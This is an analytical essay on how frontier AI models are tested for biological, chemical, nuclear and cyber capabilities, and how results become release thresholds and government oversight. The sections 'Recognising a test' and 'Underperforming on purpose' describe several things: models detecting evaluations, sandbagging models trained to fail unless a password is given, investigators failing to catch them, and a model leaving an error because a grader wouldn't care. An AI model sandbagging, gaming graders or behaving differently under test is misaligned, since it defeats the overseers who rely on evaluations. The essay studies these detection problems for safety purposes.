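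A token limit that is too small also distorts the measured trend. AISI measures progress partly by how long a human would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete. The Decoder reports that this time doubled every 40 to 50 days with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, but every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, it would grow about 276-fold or about 25-fold in a year. Neither rate is likely to last a year, but an official planning ahead would draw very different conclusions from them.

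Giving a model more computation doesn't always improve its score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the cyber tasks it failed, but doubling its limit to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer biology questions independently and took the most common answer, which didn't improve the score either. When a model runs out of tokens, testers have a reason to try again with a higher limit, but they shouldn't assume that the model was about to succeed.

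### Too little time before release

Memorandum 25 gave NNSA thirty days to evaluate a model. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range took 42.6 hours. Testers can run many copies at once, but if they want to study each result before improving the set-up for the next run, thirty days allows at most 16 rounds of that length, even working around the clock.

Tests that rely on people take even longer. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process" even for experienced researchers. It ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Opus 5, without expert red-teaming or trials with people, because it judged that the model's capabilities didn't exceed those of its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. That reasoning is partly circular, since the tests it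 left out might have shown otherwise.

Anthropic's other evidence shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic's staff also gave each model a day and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one run, Opus 5 gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In another, it kept getting stuck checking its own work and so delivered nothing.

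Anthropic took this as a sign that Opus 5 would be less useful to a well-resourced team trying to develop a new weapon. But it compared one run with two runs of an early version of Opus 5. A competent supervisor could also probably correct the fault by telling the model to stop checking and produce some designs. The experiment is reasonable evidence of what Opus 5 does when left alone for a day, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for a skilled team.

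### Changes after the test

People who download an open-weight model can train it further, and its developer can't stop them. To anticipate what an attacker could do this way, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

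The fine-tuned model was still weaker overall than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. On biology, it beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

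This is a much better basis for releasing a model than a refusal rate. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its result applies to the training methods of August 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a technique discovered after release may show that the safeguards were never sufficient. If the model is open-weight, the developer then has no way to adjust the released version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore asks developers to do this kind of testing before they publish the weights.

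Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that, on most of their biology tests, one of those models already scored at or near the same level. They didn't give the other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Models that stay on a company's servers change too. The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had the same name, but only the newer one completed the industrial range. A government that records a result under a product's name can therefore rely on a test of a version that nobody uses any more. AISI's tests of Opus 5 for dangerous behaviour also used a pre-release version.

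### Recognising a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given a random record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time, and the weakest would do so 76 per cent of the time. Newer models from each company did better than older ones.

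Asking a model whether something is a test doesn't show whether it would have wondered unprompted, but researchers can look for signs of this in the reasoning it writes before it answers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that a model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 2 per cent of cases early in an experimental training run and 20.6 per cent by the end.

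The rise shows that awareness can increase tenfold during the training of a single model, so a test may become less trustworthy as training continues. But Apollo and OpenAI were looking for covert misbehaviour, so they measured what the model chose to do. The correct answer to a chemistry question is the same whether or not it is part of a test, so awareness lowers the score on a CBRN test only if the model holds back. The 20.6 per cent figure measures how often the model mentioned a test, not how often it held back. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, so awareness could have been higher throughout.

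Company reports from 2026 suggest that the trend has continued. In May, Anthropic noted hints of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 and a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in both cases.

The July card for Opus 5 includes results from AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage safety research, which AISI had made more realistic. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of unprompted runs, and AISI mainly credits the added realism. But the model could still recognise a test. When AISI asked it to distinguish real data from artificial copies, it was right 95 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A test made up of several hundred questions about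 pathogens would be much harder to disguise than AISI's sabotage tests.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Studies summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often OpenAI's models acted covertly, but that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training against covert behaviour reduced that behaviour but also made its models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

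### Underperforming on purpose

Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In early experiments, researchers told models to do it or gave them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one such experiment. The model had the goal of advancing mathematics but learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It did worse than it otherwise would have, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. This shows that models can sandbag, but not that they do so without being told to or given a reason.

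A model could also underperform because of its developer, even if the model has no plans of its own. Taylor and colleagues note that a crude attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide it, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail government tests.

A score far below chance is one possible sign that a model is failing on purpose. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get 16 or fewer right only about 2 per cent of the time. A model that scores 5 must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to fail tended to favour options in particular positions rather than avoid the right answers. A more skilful model could also escape this check by imitating a weaker one and scoring 40, which is above chance.

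Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could identify models that had been trained to underperform. One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform unless a prompt contained a password, and gave the other three odd behaviors to confuse the investigators. After 160 hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that weren't trained to underperform. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

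The game was harder than most real cases are likely to be, because the first team trained its sandbaggers to escape detection. When a model reasons about sandbagging, that reasoning might reveal it, as the mathematics model's did. But the game shows that a government shouldn't expect reading a model's answers to be enough to catch a developer determined to cheat.

### Ways to narrow the gap

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends treating scores as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin, but the size of that margin is hard to choose. A margin of 12 points would cover the average effect of a larger token limit on Humanity's Last Exam, but would be too small for some models and unnecessary on a test like HealthBench. Testers would do better to base the margin on how fast the score was still rising at the end of their own test.

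Training a copy of the model to do its best and comparing it with the original is more reliable. In Taylor's game, training on a single correct worked answer from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging, but a tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues caution that their sandbaggers all came from one base model, and that models that sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to correct.

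This remedy is awkward for weapons tests because the worked answer has to come from the kind of task the model is sandbagging on. Training on other tasks didn't work, so a harmless substitute may fail, and a real example would contain hazardous information or, in a nuclear test, Restricted Data. Training a model not to refuse didn't restore performance either, so a helpful-only version gives no protection against sandbagging.

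Repeated testing catches improved versions of a model and lets testers use techniques that didn't exist at its release. It can also reveal suspicious drops in scores, although scores commonly drop for innocent reasons. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 per cent of cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

Testers can also examine a model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether the model is, for example, being deceptive. In Taylor's game, probes detected one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms about honest models with odd habits, such as using double negatives. Anthropic uses a tool that turns Opus 5's internal activity into short descriptions. During an expenses task that mentioned no grading, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care" just before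 the model left an error in its report. Such descriptions can reveal awareness that the model's written reasoning omits, but nobody can be sure they are accurate.

Anthropic also used an automated grader to look for sandbagging in 850 records of Opus 5's tests, including 500 from tests on known biological weapons. The grader flagged 18 as at all strange. In 16 of those, the model had found a way to get extra marks in a cyber or AI research test but declined because that would be cheating. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. If the grader could detect every case, finding none in 500 would mean that sandbagging affected at most about 0.6 per cent of the biological runs. But the grader only read what the model wrote, and that method failed against the trained sandbaggers in Taylor's game.

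For now, ordinary problems such as small token limits, missing tools and too little expert time probably hide more weapons-relevant capability than sandbagging does. Researchers have repeatedly measured the effect of token limits, while the clear cases of sandbagging come from models that someone instructed, motivated or trained to do it. Sandbagging is harder for governments to rule out, because they need a company's permission to train its private model or examine the model's internal activity. NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2026 agreements mentions models with reduced safeguards, but it doesn't mention permission to train models or examine their internal activity.

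## Turning results into thresholds

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Setting it in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result shortly before a launch. Two developers set the thresholds behind the best-documented decisions.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do |
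|---|---|
| OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm |
| OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
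| Anthropic's CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

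All four thresholds describe real-world effects, but most tests produce a score, so someone has to judge what the score implies. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

### Showing presence and showing absence

Testers can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability by using a test much easier than the dangerous task, as long as the test measures something that task requires. For example, a model that can't work out why a routine cell culture died won't be able to guide a beginner through growing a virus. Showing that a model has the capability requires a test about as hard as the dangerous task.

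Easy tests were therefore very useful while models were weak. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that all the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones pass an easy test. The 85.5 per cent of new models that fail can then be cleared as harmless. If harmless models improve until 95 per cent of them pass, only 4.5 per cent of new models fail and can be cleared. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 to 10.5 per cent.

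Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 have nearly reached this stage. Anthropic considers a score on SecureBio's virology test notable if it matches the experts' average, and in June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent, more than double that average. On one of two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.77, just below Anthropic's bar of 0.80 and below two of the company's older models. Anthropic didn't take this as a sign of safety. It found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks, and it concluded that the model hadn't really become less capable. That was probably right, but it means that failing this test, like passing it, no longer gives much evidence of what a model can do.

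When a model passes the easy tests, its developer can't show that it lacks a dangerous capability, and can't ethically confirm the capability by having someone build a weapon. Harmless trials such as Hong's are slow and leave a wide range of effects possible. Developers usually conclude that they "cannot rule out" the capability. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and released it under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

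In May 2026, Anthropic also argued that Claude Opus 4.8 lacked a dangerous capability, relying partly on the finding that it was no more capable than a model the company had already assessed. This comparison saves a lot of testing, but it can't work for a company's most capable model, and any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

*Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company's policy shifted in February 2026 from ruling capabilities in or out towards judging overall risk. The new approach is more honest when the tests can't settle the question, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

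### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use a computer for its user. It was the first product the company treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in the way the High threshold describes.

The test results were mixed. With its refusals removed, the model did better than earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median expert's 42 per cent. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Experts who tried it thought it could help graduate students considerably, but some of its mistakes could have set a less experienced person back months.

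The accumulation of small gains decided the matter. Earlier models had already been close to High, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of minor steps could take a model over the threshold. This is a good argument for precaution, because a company that asked only whether each model was much more dangerous than the last might never act.

OpenAI also ran a trial in which people without a biology background took quizzes about making two biological agents, with or without ChatGPT Agent. It tested whether the model's effect was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and got *p*-values of 0.95 and 0.99. OpenAI concluded that the model didn't have a large effect. Failing to show a large effect doesn't normally rule one out, but the conclusion holds up here because *p*-values so close to 1 would be unlikely if the effect were that large. A test for the absence of a large effect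 would give *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01.

The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect. On one quiz, people with the model scored 5.8 points higher on average, with a margin of error of about 9 points. More importantly, they used a version of the product with safeguards, so the trial measured how much help got past them. It was therefore poor evidence about the model's underlying capability and didn't conflict with the High label.

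OpenAI cites no government test of what the model could do in biology. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, and Britain's AISI instead tested the model's safeguards, using biological questions that OpenAI supplied. Over four rounds they found seven "universal" attacks, methods that get past the safeguards on many questions, and OpenAI patched all seven.

Some readers mistook the precaution for a finding. Fortune (2025) reported that the label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it couldn't show. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. Both reactions show why a developer should publish a label with the reason for it. OpenAI soon used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5.

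The opposite mistake is to treat an uncrossed threshold as proof that the model lacks the ability. Notebookcheck reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed at High for biology and chemistry, "meaning it cannot create" a new deadly virus or chemical threat entirely by itself. But a developer may leave a model at High because it has good evidence that the model can't do more, or because it lacks convincing evidence that the model can.

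### Mythos 5 and the threshold for new weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners only, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 "by default" because it did well in red-teaming and a planning exercise, and performed strongly compared with earlier models for which the company hadn't ruled out CB-1. Only compelling evidence to the contrary would have changed that, which in effect shifted the burden of proof to showing that the model wasn't CB-1.

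CB-2 was much harder to judge. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

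If all six teams were equally good, two generalist teams would still take the top two places one time in five, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic also reports no teams that worked without the model, so it's unclear how large the specialists' advantage would have been. But the graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce, which suggests the model saved a lot of time even if it didn't replace anyone's expertise.

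Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold because of weaknesses that testers had observed. The model rarely generated ideas that reviewers thought were new, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. In another exercise, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. But Anthropic called its judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

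This is a weak argument that a capability is absent. A model that fails an easy test lacks something everybody needs, but poor judgement and a shortage of new ideas would matter less to an expert team, which could supply both. Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Still, a team that has to supply the judgement and ideas hasn't replaced its world-leading specialist, so the verdict is defensible under the threshold as written.

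The wording of the threshold had recently changed, though. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the earlier version covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new one covers only models that can stand in for world-leading experts. He pointed out that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that it assumes a lack of such experts is the only obstacle that matters. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 is very close to the old wording, so the same evidence would probably have put the model past the earlier threshold.

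The company may have had a good reason for the change, since a threshold should be based on the obstacle that stops people. But a developer that revises a threshold shortly before a model approaches it invites suspicion. It could reduce some of that suspicion by publishing the verdict under both versions.

Although Anthropic judged that Fable 5 had not crossed CB-2, it added new classifiers that send requests about advanced biology to an older model. It planned to give vetted researchers access to the full version. It warned that a determined state with great resources would have a significant chance of getting access to the model without safeguards, for instance by stealing its weights. CB-2 concerns this sort of user, and the classifiers would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

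Anthropic names Deloitte, SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics among its outside partners for the chemical and biological tests, but it cites no government test in that part of the card. AISI's contributions concerned cyber attacks and the model's behaviour.

In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept the same biological safeguards. It made the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". Its summary says the model has CB-1 capabilities, whereas the June card said only that the company would treat Mythos 5 as having them. The new wording may just be shorthand. The summary doesn't attribute the verdict to any government test.

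### The first "Critical" designation

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra went through both stages within a month. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies test the model. By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra had those capabilities.

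That evidence came from its own tests and from expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

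Cyber capability is easier to demonstrate than biological capability because testers can let the model carry out the dangerous task on their own machines. Even so, OpenAI had to make a judgement. Its definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and its announcement describes one browser and one operating system in detail. It is reasonable, though not certain, to infer from those two targets that the model would succeed against many.

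The announcement cites no government test as a reason for the designation. AISI tested Astra before its release, and Notebookcheck reports that the model took malicious actions during difficult simulated challenges. That finding concerns the model's behavior, whereas the company based the designation on the model's capabilities.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, with tight limits on advanced cyber work. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these could include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that for developers using OpenAI's API, the task would simply stop.

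A week later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution was about tests of the model's behaviour, but it also applies to tests for dangerous capabilities.

### What each mistake costs

A developer can make two mistakes: restricting a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. Let *R* be the cost of wrongly restricting, *L* the cost of wrongly releasing, and *p* the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it without restrictions costs *pL* on average, and restricting it costs (1 − *p*)*R*. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

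*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*).

Suppose that wrongly restricting a model costs $200 million in lost sales and research, and that wrongly releasing one costs $20 billion on average, counting cases where nobody misuses it. The developer should then restrict the model once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1 per cent. These costs are invented, and the table shows how the threshold changes with different costs.

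| Cost of wrongly restricting | Cost of wrongly releasing | Restrict if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | 50% |
| $200 million | $2 billion | 9.1% |
| $200 million | $20 billion | 1.0% |
| $200 million | $200 billion | 0.1% |
| $20 million | $20 billion | 0.1% |

The ratio also determines how good a test has to be before a reassuring result justifies a release. Suppose the testers start with a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models finds no danger. The chance falls to 1.04 per cent, just above the 0.99 per cent threshold for restriction in the $20 billion case. A test that catches 90 per cent would lower the chance to 0.52 per cent, and the developer could release the model. In the $200 billion case, the test would have to catch about 98 per cent. In the $2 billion case, the developer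 could release the model without a test, because 5 per cent is already below the 9.1 per cent threshold.

Weaker evidence can justify a restriction that causes little disruption, as the last row of the table shows. Diverting biology questions to an older model is much less disruptive than withholding a model altogether, so Anthropic could do it without being sure about CB-2. But Anthropic acknowledged at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught harmless requests. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. On a deliberately hard test set for ChatGPT Agent, about 35 per cent of what OpenAI's main biological monitor flagged was harmless, and the monitor missed 16 per cent of what it should have caught.

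If safeguards work only part of the time and prevent a share *s* of the harm, *sL* replaces *L* in the formula. With *s* at one half, the break-even point in the $20 billion case rises from 1 to 2 per cent. Weak safeguards are therefore less likely to be worth their cost, and the harm they fail to prevent is a reason to consider withholding the model instead.

The threshold also depends on who sets it, because the developer loses the sales while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. A company that counted only a tenth of a $20 billion loss would wait until the chance of danger reached 9.1 per cent, whereas society would want it to act at 1 per cent. This is probably the best argument for giving governments some say in the decision. It isn't conclusive, since an official who gets blamed for disasters but not for delayed medicines could err just as badly by acting too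 early.

Testing a model cannot currently distinguish a 0.1 per cent chance of danger from a 1 per cent chance, and no choice of costs in the formula can fix this. If the possible harm is large enough, the formula will favour restricting almost anything, and the decision will depend more on someone's guess at the harm than on any test result.

### What a government result can compel

In the United States, a bad result from the Commerce Department's testing centre or from NNSA doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. If the centre told a company that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the company could add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. Its own policy might commit it to act, but the company can change that policy. The warning could still matter in court, because a company that had ignored it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

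Developers do make changes voluntarily. Among these four decisions, OpenAI's patches to ChatGPT Agent are the clearest case of government testers changing a product in a CBRN field before its release. The patches improved the safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't say that they delayed the launch. Only Astra was delayed, over cyber capability, and OpenAI attributes that delay to its own assessment. No company says that a government test of CBRN capability held back a model. Such a test could have affected a release without the public knowing, since a company that gets bad results early can change its plans before announcing a date.

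The European Union can go further because its AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks. A developer that learned of such a risk from a government test couldn't lawfully ignore it. Companies that sign the code of practice must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This gives a company's own thresholds some legal weight, because a signatory whose model crossed one and was released without adequate safeguards would find it hard to use the code as proof that it had complied with the Act.

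If the AI Office's own tests raise what the Act calls a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

The Commission would have to defend any such decision in court, so it would matter legally whether a test had shown a dangerous capability or had only failed to rule one out. A finding like the one on Astra would probably survive a challenge, because the Commission could show a judge working attacks. "Cannot rule out", the most common verdict in biology, would be much harder to defend as a serious and substantiated concern. A nuclear case would be harder still, because the best evidence might be an NNSA result that the Commission cannot see under American law.

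## Secret tests and outside checking

Memorandum 25 had put classified cyber tests under the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, but in the same week he gave the NSA a larger part in testing. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, he told officials to build a secret test of models' cyber abilities and to ask companies for early access to the strongest models.

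### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. It is unclear from the wording whether this determination means setting the threshold, deciding which models have crossed it, or both.

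The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for companies. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that one unsigned draft would have made the vetting compulsory. Under the signed order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence.

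The 30-day period in the order comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences, long before any general release. Under the framework, officials would see a model like that before the partners did.

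The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order doesn't mention CBRN weapons or the Department of Energy, so a model can't become "covered" because of its knowledge of pathogens or nuclear design. A specialised model that could design a dangerous virus but couldn't carry out cyberattacks would stay outside the framework. If a general model could do both, it would be covered, and officials might use the same 30 days for biological tests if the developer agreed, but the order doesn't call for such tests. For CBRN, the government's access to private models still depends on CAISI's agreements and on whatever NNSA can arrange.

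The order is relevant to attacks on infrastructure because it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access to these tools is less useful to a utility that can't update its equipment quickly.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and then declined to publish it. An official confirmed to CBS News that it was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS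 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who is allowed to read it.

Little of the framework's content has leaked. Semafor's *View*, an August column, cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to top-tier models from American developers. If so, it would exclude Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Officials can download and test those models without the developer's permission, but the framework would give them no warning before a release.

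Events in the summer of 2026 explain why Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days while officials were still writing the framework. In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

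The government can therefore stop a release in practice, although no test result obliges it to and the order creates no licence. Companies presumably consider this power when deciding whether to "volunteer" a model.

In October, pressure for more testing grew, but the framework stayed secret. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. The senators also wanted agencies to test whether models can escape the isolated environments where developers run them. Two days later, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Trump's new White House group had told AI companies to report incidents.

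### The halt on CAISSI's reports

The claim that the White House stopped CAISI from publishing comes from a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the June order. They also had it take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but her statement, as quoted, neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

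Later reporting makes it fairly certain that the centre did stop. Transformer reported the halt as fact in July. In November an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. It is less certain who gave the instruction and why. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation. The reported reason has also become less convincing, since the framework was finished in August and the halt was still in place three months later.

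Publication did not stop completely. CAISSI and AISI issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and the DualChem chemistry results came out in October. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese company's model, and Scale, not CAISSI, released the DualChem figures. CAISSI still tests models internally and works with other agencies, so officials may still see work that the public no longer can.

### What secrecy protects

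The argument for secrecy has three main premises. A published test can guide attackers, because it shows which steps experts consider important and difficult, and in cyber security it may contain a working attack. Published questions also enter training data, which makes them unreliable for testing later models. Finally, detailed results can reveal what defenders know. Suppose the NSA built a task around a flaw that only it had found in widely used software. If it announced that a model had solved the task, foreign intelligence services would know that the software had a flaw worth looking for.

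All three premises are true of some parts of a test, but not equally of every part. The table gives a rough judgement of how useful each part would be to an attacker and to an honest outsider.

| Part of the test | Value to an attacker | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers, and the deadlines | Almost none | Whether officials treat companies alike |
| Number and general type of tasks | Small | How precise the score is, and which dangers it leaves out |
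| Token limits, tools and time allowed | Small | Whether a failure means much |
| Overall verdict on a model | Some, since it shows which model to use | Whether the developer's public claims match it |
| Questions, answers and full records | Large | Whether the marking was right |

The case for secrecy is very strong for the last row and weak for the first three. It is harder to decide whether to publish the verdict. AISI has published the success rates of several leading models on its ranges, and a criminal could use these to decide which model to try to get. He could probably work that out from the companies' own announcements, though, and the best models have safeguards against this use. A verdict that an open-weight model was unusually good at biology would be more dangerous to publish, because nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

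None of the three premises explains why the White House has kept even the list of covered models secret. Semafor's columnist offers a different explanation, that there isn't much to hide yet because the private sector knows more about AI safety than the government does. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help with both attack and defence.

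That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but it concerns the government's advantage over its rivals and has little to do with keeping a test accurate. Seeking that advantage also gives the NSA a conflict of interest. The agency gathers some of its intelligence by exploiting flaws in foreign targets' software, so when a model finds a flaw, the agency could gain by leaving it unrepaired. The June order, however, promotes repairs by having the Treasury set up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute fixes. Outsiders can't tell whether the government will usually put repairs or intelligence gathering first.

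### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes testers' mistakes harder to catch. AISI publicly disclosed that a set-up mistake had made its Zero Energy range too easy, so readers could discount the result. An official who received only a one-line summary of a classified test could not do that.

Supporters of secrecy can argue that colleagues with clearances could catch the errors, if there are enough of them and they are free to disagree. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is helping to build the NSA's benchmark, has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The people checking the work may also report to the officials who designed it.

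The same reply partly answers the complaint that nobody can replicate a secret test. A second cleared team could run the same questions on the same model, which is a stronger check than most published benchmarks get. But someone would have to require and fund that second run, and the June order doesn't.

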